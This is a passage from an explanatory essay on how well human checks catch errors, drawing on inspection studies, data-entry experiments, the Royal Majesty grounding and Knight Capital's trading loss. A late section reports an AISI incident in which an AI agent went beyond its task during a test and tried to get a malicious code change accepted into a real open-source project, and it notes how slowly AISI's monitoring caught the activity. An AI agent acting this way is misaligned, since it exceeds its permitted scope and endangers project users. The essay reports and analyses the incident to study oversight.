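Giving each reviewer something different to look for may achieve more with fewer people. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 48 graduate students worked in teams of three. Some searched without a set method or used a general checklist, while others each followed a systematic procedure for finding one class of fault. The method significantly affected how well they did. Bosch Telecom later tested a related technique, perspective-based reading, with 60 professional developers. Teams using it found more distinct defects in code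 documents than teams using checklists, without extra reviewers and at a lower cost per defect.

### Typing it twice

*Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) compared two ways of checking data entry. In the study, 195 students each learned one of three methods and used it to enter 30 data sheets. One group typed the data once, another typed it once and then compared it with the sheets by eye, and a third typed everything twice and the computer flagged any differences.

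Students who checked by eye left about 31 times as many errors (2,958% more) as those who typed the data twice. They did not do significantly better than students who hadn't checked at all. Two-thirds of them got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions works together.

Both methods go through the data twice, so the number of passes can't explain the gap. In a visual check, the person sees the typed number beside the original and only has to agree with it. Typing it again forces the person to read the original, and a computer then compares the two entries, so expectations can't bias the comparison. If a typist gets one digit in 100 wrong at random, both entries will contain the same wrong digit only about once in 90,000 digits. Checking by eye with an 80% catch rate would leave one error in every 500 digits. This calculation doesn't cover a smudged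 digit that the typist misreads both times, and it assumes that people resolve every mismatch correctly.

Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 entered data sheets and had 412 students find and correct them. Typing the data a second time was the most accurate method, though slow. When students using this method made mistakes, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet, which sometimes introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a different person resolve the mismatches. That person would also need to check the original sheet, because a mismatch doesn't show which entry is wrong.

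The same experiment also compared students who read the data aloud with a partner to students who read it aloud alone. Those who worked alone were often substantially more accurate.

### More checks or better ones

These experiments therefore support changing the checking method more strongly than adding people. In the 2026 trial, a second nurse raised the catch rate by 11 percentage points on average but had no clear benefit for newer nurses. In data entry, typing the data again removed nearly all the errors that a visual check left behind. The tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of these gains, but the data entry results show that a second pass can be nearly worthless or very effective depending on how the person checks.

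The effect of making checks independent is harder to assess because few studies have tested it separately. In Douglass and colleagues' simulation, nurses who checked independently found both planted errors more often than nurses whose colleague had primed them. But the nurses themselves determined which kind of check they did, and more careful nurses may have been more likely to check independently. A proper test would randomly assign pairs to independent or primed checks of the same drugs.

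For the invoice job, someone could copy the data-entry method by typing the supplier, date and amount from a few scans before opening the agent's spreadsheet, then letting the computer compare the two. Typing every invoice would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they would have to take a sample. A random sample of 10 invoices out of 100 would include at least one error about nine times out of ten if a fault affects one row in five, but only one time in ten if a single amount is wrong. Running the same agent twice and comparing the results would cover every row with much less human work, but it would miss any mistake the agent makes both times. GPT-5's repeated failures on METR's tasks suggest there could be many such mistakes.

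## Accidents and near misses where people were checking

Typing data a second time catches errors because the typist goes back to the original. Every hour, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* marked its position by hand on a paper chart, but they copied the coordinates from the same satellite receiver that guided the autopilot, so they were repeating the machine's work without checking its source. On 10 June 1995 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where they thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

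### One receiver, 33 positions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found no faults, and there probably were none yet. The cable to the satellite antenna came loose 52 minutes into the voyage. The signal returned briefly and then disappeared for good.

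The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an hour on average. The receiver chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch alarm, and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small type for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' usual position, and the installer hadn't connected an external alarm.

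The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, but the alarm only compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both positions now came from the same speed and heading, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

The officers plotted the ship's position once an hour, or about 33 times between the loss of the signal and the grounding. None of these was an independent check on the ship's true position, because every one repeated the receiver's error. The company's written rules called for a check at least every 30 minutes, which would have produced about 66 wrong positions instead. The captain visited the bridge several times and compared the chart with the map on the radar screen, but they matched because both showed the receiver's positions.

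Each time the officers plotted a position, they could also have noticed the letters on the receiver's screen. If they had an independent 10% chance of noticing each time, they would have had a 97% chance of noticing at least once in 33 looks. Three officers took turns on four-hour watches, so one officer's tiredness can't explain the failure. All three knew what the letters meant and said they hadn't seen them. The NTSB suggests they had learned to give the letters little attention, because the same letters had appeared during brief signal failures on earlier trips. The autopilot's alarm had usually sounded during those failures, and the officers had come to rely on it.

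### Evidence from outside the receiver

The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from land. It showed no sign of malfunctioning during the voyage and gave the correct position after the grounding. Near Bermuda, the officers expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile, so the drift should have been noticeable within a few hours. By 17:00 on the second day, the gap would have been about 14 miles, but the chief officer testified to comparing the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about one mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

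More evidence arrived in the last four hours of the voyage.

| Time on 10 June | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer took it for that buoy without seeing it; it was probably another buoy about 15 miles away |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
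| 20:42 | Fishing crews saw a cruise ship in an unusual place and called it by radio | They got no answer |
| About 21:45 | The master asked whether the second buoy had come into view | The second officer hadn't seen it but said yes |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | The second officer switched to manual steering |
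| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes normally can't see. The island would have appeared on the radar if the second officer had increased the range from 6 miles to 12.

The master's questions about the buoys were requests for evidence that didn't depend on the GPS receiver. But the second officer explained afterwards that he had reported the missing buoy as seen partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", so his report depended on the receiver too. There had been a similar problem with the first buoy. The chief officer didn't tell the master that glare had kept him from seeing it, the master didn't ask, and nobody mentioned the doubt when the second officer took over.

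The ship's depth alarm might have helped too. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimates that the usual setting could have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. He might not have acted on the alarm, though, since he had already dismissed the lights and would soon dismiss the white water.

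For more than a day, the officers didn't notice the fault. In the last two hours, lookouts noticed its effects and reported them, but the second officer didn't connect the reports with a wrong position. Plotting positions from the same receiver more often wouldn't have solved either problem.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On the *Royal Majesty*, one good check at almost any time in 33 hours could have prevented the accident. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had far less time once its fault began causing damage. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

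Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth server, which still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and hadn't retested the function. The new software also reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with that setting would therefore make the eighth server keep buying or selling without counting what it had already traded.

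At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Even someone who read one might not have worried, since the function was supposed to be disabled.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

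Senior staff noticed unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits on each account, lagged behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The account where the positions were building up also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell what was wrong. At the average pace of trading that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit within a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it in time.

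The system kept trading while staff looked for the cause. To try to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still had the reused setting switched on, so they now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but here it restored the old software that was causing the problem.

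The best time for a check was before the market opened on 1 August, because trades are hard to reverse. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server. A second technician would have needed to check all eight servers, since someone who only read the first technician's notes might have missed the same server. A program could also have compared the software on each server.

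The emails gave staff another chance to act, almost an hour and a half before 9:30. After that, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate even if staff had stopped the system within five minutes. To stop it that quickly, they would have had to disconnect it before they understood the fault, and Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. An automatic comparison of orders entering and leaving the system might have limited the loss much further.

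Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A few months later, in October 2011, another system used leftover test data to offer prices to the market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, didn't ask more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders.

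### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing several agents on a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent went beyond its task, proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and tried to get the project's maintainers to accept it. A maintainer recognised the problem and refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

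The maintainer could inspect the proposed code instead of relying on the agent's account of it. A member of the public had also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and another user publicly warned that the change contained malware, according to excerpts from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026). AISI's summary doesn't make clear whether the maintainer had already spotted the problem by then, so the maintainer may not have caught it unaided.

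The maintainer also had an advantage over the ship's officers, because a proposed change has no effect on a project until someone accepts it. A maintainer who is busy or unsure can leave the change alone, whereas the *Royal Majesty* kept sailing towards the shoal while its officers did nothing. A maintainer who approves changes out of habit loses this protection.

AISI's own checks were slower. The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July, but the institute discovered it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test as it ran, so for up to three days the people who could stop the agent's proposals were mostly outsiders who didn't know a test was under way.

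AISI credits human judgement and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and sharing the records with METR for an independent review. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also call for test environments in which a model couldn't do harm even if it tried.

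This caution seems right, because catching one error is weak evidence that a person will catch the next. Someone with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would still stop the first harmful change they saw about one time in seven.

### What accident reports leave out

Suppose 1,000 faults reach a reviewer and every missed fault causes an accident. A reviewer who catches 99% of them lets 10 accidents happen, and one who catches 10% lets 900 happen. In both cases, investigators who study the accidents will find that the reviewer missed the fault in every one.

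The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had noticed and dealt with earlier losses of the satellite signal, but the NTSB reported this only because the ship later ran aground. About 200 similar navigation systems were in service at the time, and its report doesn't include a count of the faults their crews caught.

Near misses are also reported selectively. People know about the refused code change because AISI discovered the incident and chose to publish it. Government institutes rarely report on the bad changes that maintainers routinely reject. Comparing a famous accident with a famous catch therefore can't show which kind of check is more reliable.

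Hindsight also makes missed signs look more obvious than they were. Investigators knew the red lights came from Nantucket, but they didn't record how many harmless lights the lookouts had reported on earlier trips. The NTSB did allow for hindsight in one case. It thought the second officer's failure to answer the fishing crews was reasonable, because their calls didn't sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was.

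The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, so its order focuses on the controls that Knight lacked. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. The order is good evidence for the sequence of events, but weaker evidence that any one of the missing controls would have prevented the loss.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. On the *Royal Majesty*, qualified people checked a machine every hour for more than a day and missed an error that kept growing. At Knight, people noticed a fault almost immediately and then made it worse. Neither case shows how common such failures are. To estimate that, an organisation would have to record the faults its reviewers catch and look for the ones they miss. AISI has started looking for missed faults by auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.
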